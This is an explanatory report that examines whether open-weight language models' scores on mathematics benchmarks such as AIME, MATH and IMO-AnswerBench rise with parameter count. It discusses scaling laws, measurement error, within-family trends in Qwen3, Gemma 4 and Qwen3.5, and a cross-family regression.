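# Does benchmark accuracy track parameter count in open-weight language models? Mathematical reasoning and its exceptions

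## What is being compared when accuracy is plotted against model size?

A language model is a program that predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. It computes each prediction through a long series of multiplications and additions, using numbers called parameters, or weights, that are adjusted during training to improve the predictions. The parameter count, written N, is the usual measure of a model's size, and a "7B" model has about seven billion parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so outsiders know its size and can run their own tests on it. A chart of accuracy against size has one dot per model, with the parameter count along the bottom and the share of correct answers on a mathematics test up the side. The more closely the dots follow a rising line, the more reliably one can infer a model's mathematical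 ability from its size. The relationship also matters for cost, since larger models are more expensive to train and run.

### What the size axis counts

In a dense model, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into parallel blocks called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The French developer Mistral built its Small 4 model with 128 experts, 4 of which process any one token. Such a model has two parameter counts. The total count includes all stored parameters, and the active count includes only those that process a given token. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company's flagship, Mistral Large 4, has one trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. Mistral opened the model's weights in October 2026.

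Large 4 is more than 300 times larger than a dense 3B model by total parameters, but only about 16 times larger by active parameters. The total determines how much memory the model takes up, and the active count determines how much arithmetic each token requires. Published comparisons usually give the total. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report on a small model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo, gives totals of up to one trillion parameters for the models it compares with its own.

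A model family is a set of models in several sizes that one developer releases with largely the same data and training method. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) gives Llama 2 as an example, with versions at 7B, 13B and 70B parameters. Within a family, size changes while much else stays the same, but different families also differ in their data, their methods and how efficiently they turn computation into ability. A shared product name is not quite enough to make a family in this sense. For example, the Mistral 3 release (Mistral, December 2025) includes dense models of 3B, 8B and 14B parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 675B total and 41B active parameters.

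Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a vast body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained further for particular tasks. All later training is post-training. The developer may fine-tune the model on worked solutions, often written by a stronger model (this is distillation), and may then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the procedure reinforces the attempts that end in a correct answer. A reasoning-tuned model has learned through post-training to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

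Post-training changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number. Xu and colleagues applied both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The original and post-trained models have the same position on the size axis, however much their scores differ.

### Why size was expected to matter

The expectation rests on experiments about loss. Loss is a penalty for poor prediction, averaged over a large body of text, and it is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, as long as training text is plentiful, loss falls as a power of size:

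L(N) = (N꜀ / N)^0.076

Here N꜀ is a constant they fitted to the results. The exponent is small, so loss falls slowly as models grow. Doubling the parameter count multiplies the loss by about 0.95, and increasing it tenfold multiplies the loss by about 0.84. Because multiplying size by a given factor always reduces loss by the same proportion, analysts plot size on a logarithmic axis, where 1B, 10B and 100B are evenly spaced. Kaplan and colleagues found a law of the same shape for the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.095.

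Parameters and data together determine how much computation training takes. For each token, each parameter contributes roughly one multiplication and one addition to the prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, or four more. With D for the number of training tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For a mixture-of-experts model, the N in this formula is the active count, since idle experts do no arithmetic.

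Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how best to divide a fixed budget C between the two factors. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first term, E, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, because text is never wholly predictable. The second term falls only with more parameters and the third only with more training tokens, so making a model larger cannot remove the loss caused by too little training text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they compared Chinchilla, a 70B model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with Gopher, a 280B model trained on 300 billion. By the 6ND formula, the two runs took similar amounts of compute, 5.9 × 10²³ and 5.0 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla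 did better on a wide range of tests with a quarter of the parameters.

Model size is only one of two factors, along with the amount of training data, and developers have since moved far from the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a 7B model would be trained on 140 billion tokens. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that the open model OLMo-7B was trained on 2.46 trillion, 17.5 times as many. Two 7B models can therefore have the same position on the size axis even though one was trained with more than 17 times as much computation as the other. They can also differ in the quality of their training text and in their post-training.

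Loss and accuracy also measure different things. Loss is an average over every token, whereas a mathematics problem has one answer at the end of many steps, and a single early mistake can make that answer wrong. A smooth fall in loss therefore does not determine how many points a model will gain on a given test.

### The mathematics tests

Five tests recur in comparisons of open-weight models. The easiest is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It consists of word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and sixteen people share them equally, so each person gets six. Cobbe and colleagues judge that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem.

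Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced MATH, a collection of problems from American high-school contests, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The problems span seven subjects and five difficulty levels. To get a rough human benchmark, the researchers gave 20 problems to a handful of university students. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

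The hardest level of MATH includes problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifier for the US olympiad. Developers also use each year's AIME as a separate test, labelled by year (AIME25, AIME26). The Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is harder. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests models on newly held competitions, lists scores of 84.4% on the AIME and 66.8% on HMMT for the top 1% of human participants. Different people enter the two contests, so these scores are only a rough guide to relative difficulty.

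For IMO-AnswerBench, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, chose olympiad problems from around the world and altered them, for example by changing numbers or adding irrelevant details, to make memorised answers less useful. The problems range from pre-olympiad level to the hardest questions at the IMO. Model scores support the order of the last three tests. In Xu and colleagues' tables, the 671B model DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) scores 87.5% on AIME25, 79.4% on HMMT25 and 60.8% on IMO-AnswerBench.

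| Test | Problems scored | Form of the answer | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 1,000 | a number | match with the correct number |
| MATH | 5,000 (often a subset of 500) | a number or expression | exact match, after rules that standardise notation |
| AIME | 30 a year, in two papers of 15 | a whole number from 0 to 999 | match with the correct number |
| HMMT (February) | 30 in 2025, 33 in 2026 | often a fraction, root or other expression | mathematical equivalence |
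| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | a short answer of any form | a language model compares it with the correct answer |

*USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, explains that the 2026 HMMT set has 33 problems because MathArena left out those that ask for a proof or a construction. Luong and colleagues checked their language-model marker against human graders, and the two agreed on 791 of 800 answers. All five tests are scored only on the final answer, which is a more serious limitation than using a language model as the marker, because a lucky guess or a faulty argument that reaches the right answer earns full credit.

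Luong and colleagues also described GSM8K, MATH and the AIME as close to saturation in 2025. Once most models score above 90%, there is little room left for a larger one to do better, and the dots flatten out for reasons that have nothing to do with size. (Past contest problems may also have found their way into a model's training data, a problem known as contamination.)

The score on the vertical axis is usually Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with a single answer. Models generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next. Testers therefore average over several runs. MathArena uses four; Xu and colleagues used 64 for most of their mathematics tests and 16 for IMO-AnswerBench. Averaging explains how their model can score 94.3% on the 30 problems of AIME26, even though no single run can score between 93.3% (28 correct) and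 96.7% (29 correct).

### Fitting a line to the dots

A log-linear fit is a straight line of accuracy against the logarithm of N. Suppose that a family has three models, at 1B, 10B and 100B, and that they score 40%, 70% and 70%. The line that minimises the sum of the squared misses is

accuracy = 45 + 15 × log₁₀(N in billions)

The fitted line has a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in size. For the three models it gives 45%, 60% and 75%, which miss the real scores by 5, 10 and 5 points, and the squares of these misses add up to 150. Without knowing size, the best single guess for every model would be the average, 60%. That guess misses by 20, 10 and 10 points, and the squares add up to 600. R² is therefore 1 − 150/600 = 0.75, meaning that the line accounts for three quarters of the variation in accuracy.

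In this example, accuracy did not improve from 10B to 100B, yet the line still has a respectable R² of 0.75. Three points are a weak test of a linear fit. Ruan and colleagues note that open families typically come in only three to five sizes, which they consider too few for reliable predictions. A straight line also has no upper limit, and this one would predict 105% accuracy for a 10,000B model.

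Real extrapolations have missed by more. Hendrycks and colleagues found that accuracy on MATH rose from 5.4% to 6.9% between a 0.1B and a 1.5B model, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, which agrees with their estimate that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters. For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues extended a log-linear trend in 2021 and estimated that a score of 80% would require 10¹⁶ parameters. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a 1.3B model, with a second small model choosing among its answers. The earlier trend held only for the training methods of its time. The 1.3B model was trained on a large set of synthetic problems with solutions written as short computer programs, and parameter count does not reflect that kind of change.

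### How precise a single score is

Each dot has an error of its own, which is large when the test is short. The 30 problems in one year's AIME are a small sample of those the examiners might have set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions as a random draw from a much larger unseen pool. The standard error is then the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on the whole pool. For one answer per problem, with accuracy p and n problems, it is

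SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 94% accuracy on the AIME, the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 30), or 4.3 points. A 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, about 8.5 points, although the formula is only approximate so close to 100%. At the same accuracy, the standard error would be 1.2 points on the 400 problems of IMO-AnswerBench and 0.3 points on the full MATH test.

Averaging over 64 runs does not solve this. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the error into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and averaging reduces it. Data noise arises from the choice of questions, and repeat runs do not reduce it. The 4.3 points cover both, so they are an upper limit for the data noise alone. Real models fall between two extremes. If a model always solved 94% of the problems in the AIME pool and never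 solved the rest, every run would return the same result, and the data noise would be the full 4.3 points. If it solved each problem on 94% of its attempts, there would be no data noise, and averaging over 64 runs would reduce the error to about half a point.

MathArena's error formula treats all answers, four per problem, as independent, which gives an error of 2.2 points at 94% accuracy. That is a reasonable, even cautious, estimate of how much the model's score would vary if it attempted the same 30 problems again. It is too small for a new set of AIME problems, and Miller warns against pooling answers this way.

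Comparisons between two models can be more precise than these figures suggest if both took the same test. Wang found that similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so part of the error in their scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other. But this calculation needs problem-by-problem results for both models, and most published tables give only overall scores. Xu and colleagues took scores for competing models from other developers' reports and public leaderboards where they could. On a 30-problem test, a one-point gap in such a table is less than a third of a problem.

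## Does accuracy rise with size inside a single family?

Within a single family, larger models usually score higher on mathematics than smaller ones. In recent families, however, most of the improvement comes among the smaller models, and each later doubling in size adds only a few points.

### Six sizes of Qwen3

Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025, allows an unusually clean comparison because Alibaba pretrained all six of its dense models, from 0.6B to 32B, on the same 36 trillion tokens. Since the data is fixed, training compute rises in proportion to size, and by the 6ND formula the 32B model took about 53 times as much as the 0.6B model.

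The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for both the base and the post-trained models. The post-trained models can answer directly or, in what the Qwen team calls thinking mode, write out a long chain of reasoning first.

| Model | MATH, base model | MATH-500, thinking | AIME25, direct answer | AIME25, thinking | AIME25 points per doubling, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
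| 0.6B | 32.4% | 77.6% | 2.6% | 15.1% | – |
| 1.7B | 43.5% | 93.4% | 9.8% | 36.8% | 14.4 |
| 4B | 54.1% | 97.0% | 19.1% | 65.6% | 23.3 |
| 8B | 60.8% | 97.4% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 1.7 |
| 14B | 62.0% | 96.8% | 23.3% | 70.4% | 3.8 |
| 32B | 61.6% | 97.2% | 20.2% | 72.9% | 2.1 |

The last column shows each gain divided by the number of doublings in size. Going from 1.7B to 4B is 1.23 doublings and adds 28.8 points, or 23.3 points per doubling. Each doubling adds 14 to 23 points on AIME25 up to 4B, but only 2 to 4 points beyond that.

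A log-linear fit to the six thinking-mode scores has a slope of 35 points per tenfold increase in size and an R² of 0.86. Despite the high R², the line misses the bend in the curve. It predicts 51% for the 4B model, which scores 65.6%, and 83% for the 32B model, which scores 72.9%.

The family also has two mixture-of-experts models. In thinking mode, the larger one (235B total, 22B active) scores 81.5% on AIME25, where the fitted line predicts an impossible 113%. The smaller one (30B total, 3B active) scores 70.9%, about the same as the 14B dense model and far above the expected score of a 3B dense model. Total parameters predict the two models' scores on this test better than active parameters do.

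Alibaba reported these scores itself, and they depend partly on the test set-up. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026), a study of mathematical word problems, lists 15.4% on AIME25 for the 0.6B model, almost the same as Alibaba's figure. But it lists 62.4% on MATH-500, 15 points lower than Alibaba's thinking-mode score.

### Newer families

Gemma 4 is Google DeepMind's 2026 family of open-weight models. Its two smallest members are hard to rank by size because much of their storage goes to large tables used only for lookups. Google DeepMind therefore quotes a smaller "effective" parameter count for them, as its model card *Gemma 4 31B* explains. The Gemma scores below come from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026). The other scores are for Qwen3.5, Alibaba's family from early 2026, and come from Qwen's model cards for the 2B model, the three mid-sized models and the largest model.

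| Model | Total parameters | Active or effective parameters | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1B | 2.3B | AIME26 | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B | 4.5B | AIME26 | 42.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12B | 12B | AIME26 | 77.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 25B | 3.8B | AIME26 | 88.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 31B | AIME26 | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2B | 2B | HMMT, Feb. 2025 | 22.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 27B | HMMT, Feb. 2025 | 92.0% |
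| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B | 3B | HMMT, Feb. 2025 | 89.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122B | 10B | HMMT, Feb. 2025 | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 17B | HMMT, Feb. 2025 | 94.8% |

In Gemma 4, accuracy rises most steeply between E4B and 12B. The gain there is 25 points per doubling of parameter count if E4B is measured by its effective size, and about 60 if by its total size. From 12B to 31B, the gain is 9 points per doubling.

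The 31B model's lead over the 26B-A4B model is negligible. All the Gemma scores are multiples of 1/120, which is consistent with four runs on 30 problems. If so, the 31B model gave 107 correct answers out of 120 and the 26B-A4B model gave 106.

Qwen3.5 gains 69 points between 2B and 27B, or about 18 points per doubling in size. The 397B model has almost 15 times as many total parameters as the 27B model but scores only 2.8 points higher, which is less than one problem out of 30. The 27B model also scores slightly higher than the 122B model, but the standard error on a 30-problem test is 5 points at 92% accuracy. On the November 2025 HMMT, the 122B model scores higher, 90.3% to 89.8%.

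OpenAI's gpt-oss family has only two sizes, 20B and 120B, which is enough to estimate a slope but not the shape of a curve. In a comparison by Qwen, the two models score 71.5% and 80.1% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. That is a gain of about 3 points per doubling of parameter count. The larger model scores 90.0% on both the February and the November HMMT, which leaves little room for further gains from size on those tests.

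Qwen4 is too new for this kind of comparison. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, put the flagship at 2.4 trillion parameters. An open-weight model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, appeared in Qwen's *Collections* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early December 2026.

### How much of the flattening is a ceiling effect?

Gains in percentage points must shrink as scores approach 100%. If doubling a model's size removes a third of its errors, accuracy rises 20 points when the model gets 60% of problems wrong but only 1 point when it gets 3% wrong. One way to account for this ceiling is to measure the share of errors that each doubling removes. If the ceiling alone caused the flattening, that share should stay about the same as models grow.

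On GSM8K, the Qwen3 base models rise from 59.6% at 0.6B to 87.8% at 4B and 93.4% at 32B. Each doubling in model size adds about 10 points below 4B and about 2 points above it. The share of remaining errors removed per doubling falls less sharply, from 35% to 19%, so most of the flattening is a ceiling effect.

On AIME25 in thinking mode, by contrast, each doubling of parameter count removes about 28% of errors below 4B but only 8% above it. The gains shrink at a score of about 66%, with a third of the problems still unsolved, so the 100% ceiling can explain only a small part of the flattening.

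The base models also level off on MATH, at about 62%. The test has 5,000 problems, enough to rule out a gain of more than about 1.5 points from 14B to 32B. The 235B base model scores 71.8%, so higher scores were possible. The previous generation of base models, Qwen2.5, instead improved on MATH with each increase in size across seven models, from 19.5% at 0.5B to 62.1% at 72B.

Accuracy gains should slow somewhat even without a ceiling, because in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula each doubling in size reduces the loss by less than the one before. But the formula predicts a gradual slowdown, while Qwen3's gains on AIME25 slow suddenly after 4B.

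Scores close to the ceiling can also hide real differences. Gemma 4's 26B-A4B and 31B models are almost tied on AIME26, but they score 8.7% and 19.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions across many subjects. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives them 31 and 39 on its general index of ability (*Gemma 4*, 2026). Qwen3.5-27B scores 42 on the same index, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports 27 and 32 for the 4B and 9B models of that family. These measures cover much more than mathematics, so the extra points may reflect broader knowledge rather than better mathematical reasoning.

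### Does post-training narrow the gaps?

On MATH it appears to. The 0.6B and 32B base models of Qwen3 are 29 points apart. After post-training, in thinking mode, they are 20 points apart on MATH-500. The gap between 4B and 32B shrinks from 7.5 points to 0.2, the equivalent of one problem in 500. (The two tests are not identical, since MATH-500 is a subset of the full set.)

Much of this narrowing is again due to the ceiling. The 0.6B model makes 1.8 times as many errors as the 32B model before post-training and 8 times as many afterwards, because the 32B model then makes almost none. The smallest model has therefore fallen further behind in relative terms. For models of 4B and above, the gap on MATH-500 has almost disappeared by either measure.

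On a harder test, the gaps between model sizes grow when the models reason at length. Yang and colleagues did not include the AIME in their base-model tests, but the post-trained models' two answering modes allow a similar comparison. On AIME25, the 0.6B and 32B models are 18 points apart when they answer directly and 58 points apart in thinking mode. The gap between the 4B and 32B models also widens, from 1 point to 7. Training a model to reason at length therefore does not reliably make size less important. It narrows the gaps in points on a test that small models can nearly master, but can widen them on a harder one.

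### Where the order breaks

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 elementary tasks, such as adding up a list of numbers, sorting it or finding its median. A program generated the problems from random numbers, so no model could have memorised the answers. Each open-weight model was given 42,000 problems.

In Srivastava and colleagues' data, scores rose in 13 of the 14 steps up in size across the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and older Llama 3 models. The exception was in Qwen3, whose models scored 50.0%, 70.2%, 81.9%, 82.1%, 86.5% and 84.1%, from smallest to largest. The 32B model scored 2.4 points below the 14B model, and the researchers correctly concluded that more parameters do not guarantee better results.

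The one reversal is also weak evidence. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the test three times and report a standard deviation of about 3 points for each model, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 2.3 points, about as large as the difference itself.

The 32B model was also worse at following instructions (93.1% against 99.3%), which in this test probably means putting the answer in the requested format. If every badly formatted answer was marked wrong, the 32B model was right on 90.4% of its well-formatted answers and the 14B model on 87.2%. Those figures are too high, because the marking program could recover some answers in other formats, but formatting alone could still account for the reversal.

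Wang's tables on evaluation noise provide a second example, with scores for Qwen3 models on questions from the GMAT, a business-school admissions exam, and on a GRE physics test for graduate-school applicants. The standard errors, in points, are for one answer per question.

| Qwen3 model | GMAT | Standard error | GRE physics | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.2% | 5.2 | 39.8% | 5.7 |
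| 1.7B | 60.3% | 5.1 | 48.2% | 5.8 |
| 4B | 80.0% | 4.2 | 71.9% | 5.2 |
| 8B | 87.0% | 3.5 | 72.0% | 5.2 |
| 14B | 90.9% | 3.0 | 71.1% | 5.2 |
| 32B | 94.2% | 2.4 | 67.9% | 5.4 |

The GMAT scores rise with each increase in size, whereas the physics scores level off at 4B and then drop 4.0 points by 32B. If the errors of the 4B and 32B models are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(5.2² + 5.4²), or 7.5 points. The published scores are averages over 11 or 12 runs, which lowers the standard error to about 6 points. Comparing the models question by question would reduce it further, but it would have to fall to about 2 points to establish the drop.

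Accuracy on the GMAT rises with model size, but the differences between adjacent sizes are no better established. The 32B model's 3.3-point lead over the 14B model is also smaller than its standard error. The 14-point rise from 4B to 32B on the GMAT and the 24-point rise from 1.7B to 4B on the physics test are large enough to distinguish from noise.

Some of the physics scores may not reflect ability in physics. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, also in the tables, scores 83.6% on the GMAT but only 12.8% on the physics test, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The marking program probably could not read many of its answers, and a milder form of the same problem could have lowered Qwen3-32B's score.

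The 32B model also scores below the 14B model in several of Alibaba's own results. As a base model, it is 0.4 points behind on MATH. When both models answer directly, it is 1.4 points behind on MATH-500, 0.7 on AIME24 and 3.1 on AIME25. No single gap is large enough to show that the 14B model is better, but together they suggest that the 32B model has little or no advantage in mathematics when the models do not reason at length. In thinking mode, the 32B model is ahead on MATH-500 and both AIME tests, though by at most 2.5 points.

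### Small models that learned from their larger siblings

Models in the same family can differ in training as well as size. Yang and colleagues put Qwen3-32B and the 235B model through four stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning. They trained the five smaller dense models mainly by distillation, with those two large models as teachers. The scores of the 4B, 8B and 14B models therefore partly reflect what the larger models had learned.

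An experiment with the 8B model gives a rough idea of how much distillation matters. The Qwen team took a partly trained version that scored 42.8% on AIME25 and continued training it with either reinforcement learning or further distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 55.5%, while distillation raised it to 65.5% in about a tenth of the computing time. That 10-point difference is larger than the 5.6-point gap between the finished 8B and 32B models. Without a large teacher, accuracy would probably have risen more steeply with size above 4B.

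The larger model's training may also flatten the curve. Qwen3-32B scored 83.8% on AIME24 after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Two further training stages, meant to make the model more versatile, lowered its score to 81.4%. Yang and colleagues accepted the loss in exchange for better general performance.

Using base models does not always avoid the problem. According to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), Google used distillation even in the pretraining of Gemma 3, and the Gemma Team describes Gemma 4's pretraining as similar. If Gemma 4 was distilled this way, part of its base models' ability also comes from a stronger teacher model.

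## Does size still predict accuracy when different families share one chart?

Across families, size roughly predicts mathematical accuracy. Larger models tend to score higher when a chart runs from a few billion parameters to a trillion, but two models of the same size can be 17 points apart. The strength of the correlation depends heavily on which models and which test the chart includes.

### Twenty models on one line

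Xu and colleagues give IMO-AnswerBench scores for 20 open-weight models besides their own, VibeThinker-3B. The regression below is this report's own calculation from those scores, with size measured by total parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Score | Value on the line | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 28.7% | 45.9% | −17.2 |
| Hunyuan-4B-Instruct | 4B | 39.6% | 47.6% | −8.0 |
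| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 4B | 51.6% | 47.6% | +4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 48.7% | 47.6% | +1.1 |
| Olmo-3-Think | 7B | 49.4% | 51.0% | −1.6 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 7B | 53.9% | 51.0% | +2.9 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | 7B | 60.6% | 51.0% | +9.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12B | 54.9% | 54.2% | +0.7 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14B | 46.2% | 55.1% | −8.9 |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | 14B | 63.4% | 55.1% | +8.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20B | 61.9% | 57.2% | +4.7 |
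| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30B | 70.4% | 59.7% | +10.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 120B | 75.6% | 68.0% | +7.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 229B | 66.3% | 71.8% | −5.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 235B | 70.5% | 72.0% | −1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397B | 80.9% | 75.1% | +5.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 671B | 60.8% | 78.3% | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 78.3% | 78.3% | 0.0 |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 82.5% | 78.9% | +3.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B | 81.8% | 80.7% | +1.1 |

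The least-squares line is

accuracy = 39.3 + 13.8 × log₁₀(N in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore goes with a gain of 13.8 points. The scores' squared distances from the line add up to 1,210, compared with 4,197 from the average score of 61.3%, so R² is 1 − 1,210/4,197, or 0.71. The typical distance from the line is √(1,210/18), or 8.2 points. The divisor is 18 rather than 20 because the fit estimates two numbers from the data, the slope and the intercept. The slope's standard error is 2.1 points, too small for chance to explain the upward trend.

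A more complex curve would not remove much of the scatter. Four sizes appear more than once in the table, and scores at those sizes have a pooled standard deviation of 8.6 points around each size's average, about as large as the typical distance from the line. Any formula based on size alone would predict the same score for both 14B models, but Ministral 3 Reasoning scores 17.2 points higher than Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

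Models of the same size also differ on easier mathematics, even when one team tests them all. On Srivastava and colleagues' elementary arithmetic tasks, Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 69.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 86.5%. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) compared three models of about 4B parameters on three mathematics datasets under the same local conditions, and every pair differed significantly in accuracy. Prompt formatting may explain part of that result, since the study leaves open whether Phi-3's low score reflects ability or a badly matched prompt.

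Release date accounts for some of the scatter. DeepSeek R1 and V3.2 both have 671B parameters, but V3.2 came out about six months later and scores 17.5 points higher. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), a study of Japanese riddles, found that parameter count did not predict accuracy among the models it tested, but newer models tended to do better.

Putting active parameters on the horizontal axis would reorder the models. According to *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, gpt-oss-120B has 5.1B active parameters, so it would move to the left of the three 7B models, which it beats by 15 to 26 points. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 would swap places, since *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) lists 32B active parameters for Kimi and 37B for DeepSeek.

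The medical study also includes a pair of models that allows a small, direct comparison of total and active parameters as predictors of accuracy. Qwen3.5-35B has more total parameters than Qwen3.5-9B but only 3B active ones. With reasoning switched off in both, the 35B model scored 4.3 points higher on multiple-choice questions. One pair tested in medicine is thin evidence, but the result agrees with the Qwen3 results on AIME25, where total parameters also predicted accuracy better than active parameters did.

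### How the choice of models changes the fit

R² depends on how widely the sizes are spread as well as on how closely the scores follow the line. For a fitted line,

R² = b² × V / (b² × V + S)

where b is the slope, V is the variance of log₁₀ N and S is the average squared miss. For the 20 models, V is 0.79, so b² × V is about 150. S is about 60, and R² comes to 150/210, or 0.71. Among the eight models above 100B, V is only 0.089. With the same slope and the same scatter, b² × V would be 17 and R² would fall to 17/77, or 0.22. Size would matter exactly as much as before, point for point, but the correlation would look weak. Statisticians call this range restriction.

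The actual R² among those eight models is lower still, at 0.08, mostly because of DeepSeek R1, without which it is 0.47. The slope for all eight is 7 points per tenfold increase in size, with a standard error of 10. This is consistent with no effect of size and with the full 13.8 points, so the low R² does not show that size stops mattering above 100B.

Size is therefore a poor basis for choosing among large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's report on its newer family, also reports that V4-Flash at its highest reasoning setting scored higher on mathematics and coding than Kimi K2.6, the best earlier open model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts V4-Flash at 284B parameters and Kimi K2.6 at one trillion.

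The 12 models of 30B or less cover a tenfold range of sizes, about as wide on a logarithmic axis as the range from 120B to 1,000B. Yet their R² is 0.61, because their slope is much steeper, at 28 points per tenfold increase. The pattern resembles the flattening within the Qwen3 family, where most of the gain also came at small sizes. But the 20 models alone are not enough to establish that the slope flattens at larger sizes, because the difference between the two slopes is 21 points, with a standard error of 12.

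A single unusual model can also weaken the fit. VibeThinker-3B, which owes its score to intensive post-training, reaches 76.4% on IMO-AnswerBench, while the line fitted to the other 20 models predicts 45.9% for a 3B model. Including it lowers R² from 0.71 to 0.54 and the slope from 13.8 to 11.9 points, and raises the typical miss from 8.2 to 10.3 points. It has this much influence because the method squares each miss. Its 30.5-point miss from the original line becomes 930 when squared, more than three quarters of the sum of the other 20 models' squared misses.

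Whether to include VibeThinker-3B depends on the purpose of the chart. The 20-model line is better for estimating an ordinary 3B model's score, though even this estimate can be far too high, as it is for SmolLM3. VibeThinker-3B alone is enough to show that a 3B model can reach 76%, provided that its score holds up.

The scores may also rest on different prompts, output limits and numbers of runs, because Xu and colleagues took them from other reports and leaderboards where they could. Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) found that every model with an adjustable reasoning effort scored higher at its maximum setting than at its minimum on *JFinBench*, a test built from Japanese finance exams. Only the two gpt-oss models among the 20 entries in the regression have a stated effort level.

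Even a model's name and size may not identify which version was tested. The original Qwen3-4B scored 65.6% on AIME25 in Alibaba's report, while Xu and colleagues list 81.3% for the later Thinking-2507 version, which has the same parameter count. The regression uses the later version. The scatter in the regression therefore reflects differences in versions and testing as well as in the families' ability, and the published scores are not enough to separate these effects.

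### An easy test hides the effect of size

Two models can score almost the same on one test and clearly differently on another. The table below compares gpt-oss-20B with GLM-5, which has 37 times as many parameters. The last row is another new calculation, for the 18 models in the regression that have scores on both tests.

| | AIME26 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 90.2% | 61.9% |
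| GLM-5 (744B) | 95.8% | 82.5% |
| Gap in points | 5.6 | 20.6 |
| Gap in problems | 1.7 of 30 | 82 of 400 |
| Share of errors removed | 57% | 54% |
| R² against size, 18 models | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The gap on AIME26 is smaller than its standard error, which is 6.5 points if the two models' errors are independent, but the gap on IMO-AnswerBench is more than six standard errors. Someone who saw only the AIME scores could reasonably conclude that the extra 724 billion parameters made no difference.

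GLM-5 reduces errors by a similar proportion on both tests, making 57% fewer than gpt-oss-20B on AIME26 and 54% fewer on IMO-AnswerBench. The gap in points is small on AIME26 because gpt-oss-20B is already within 10 points of a perfect score.

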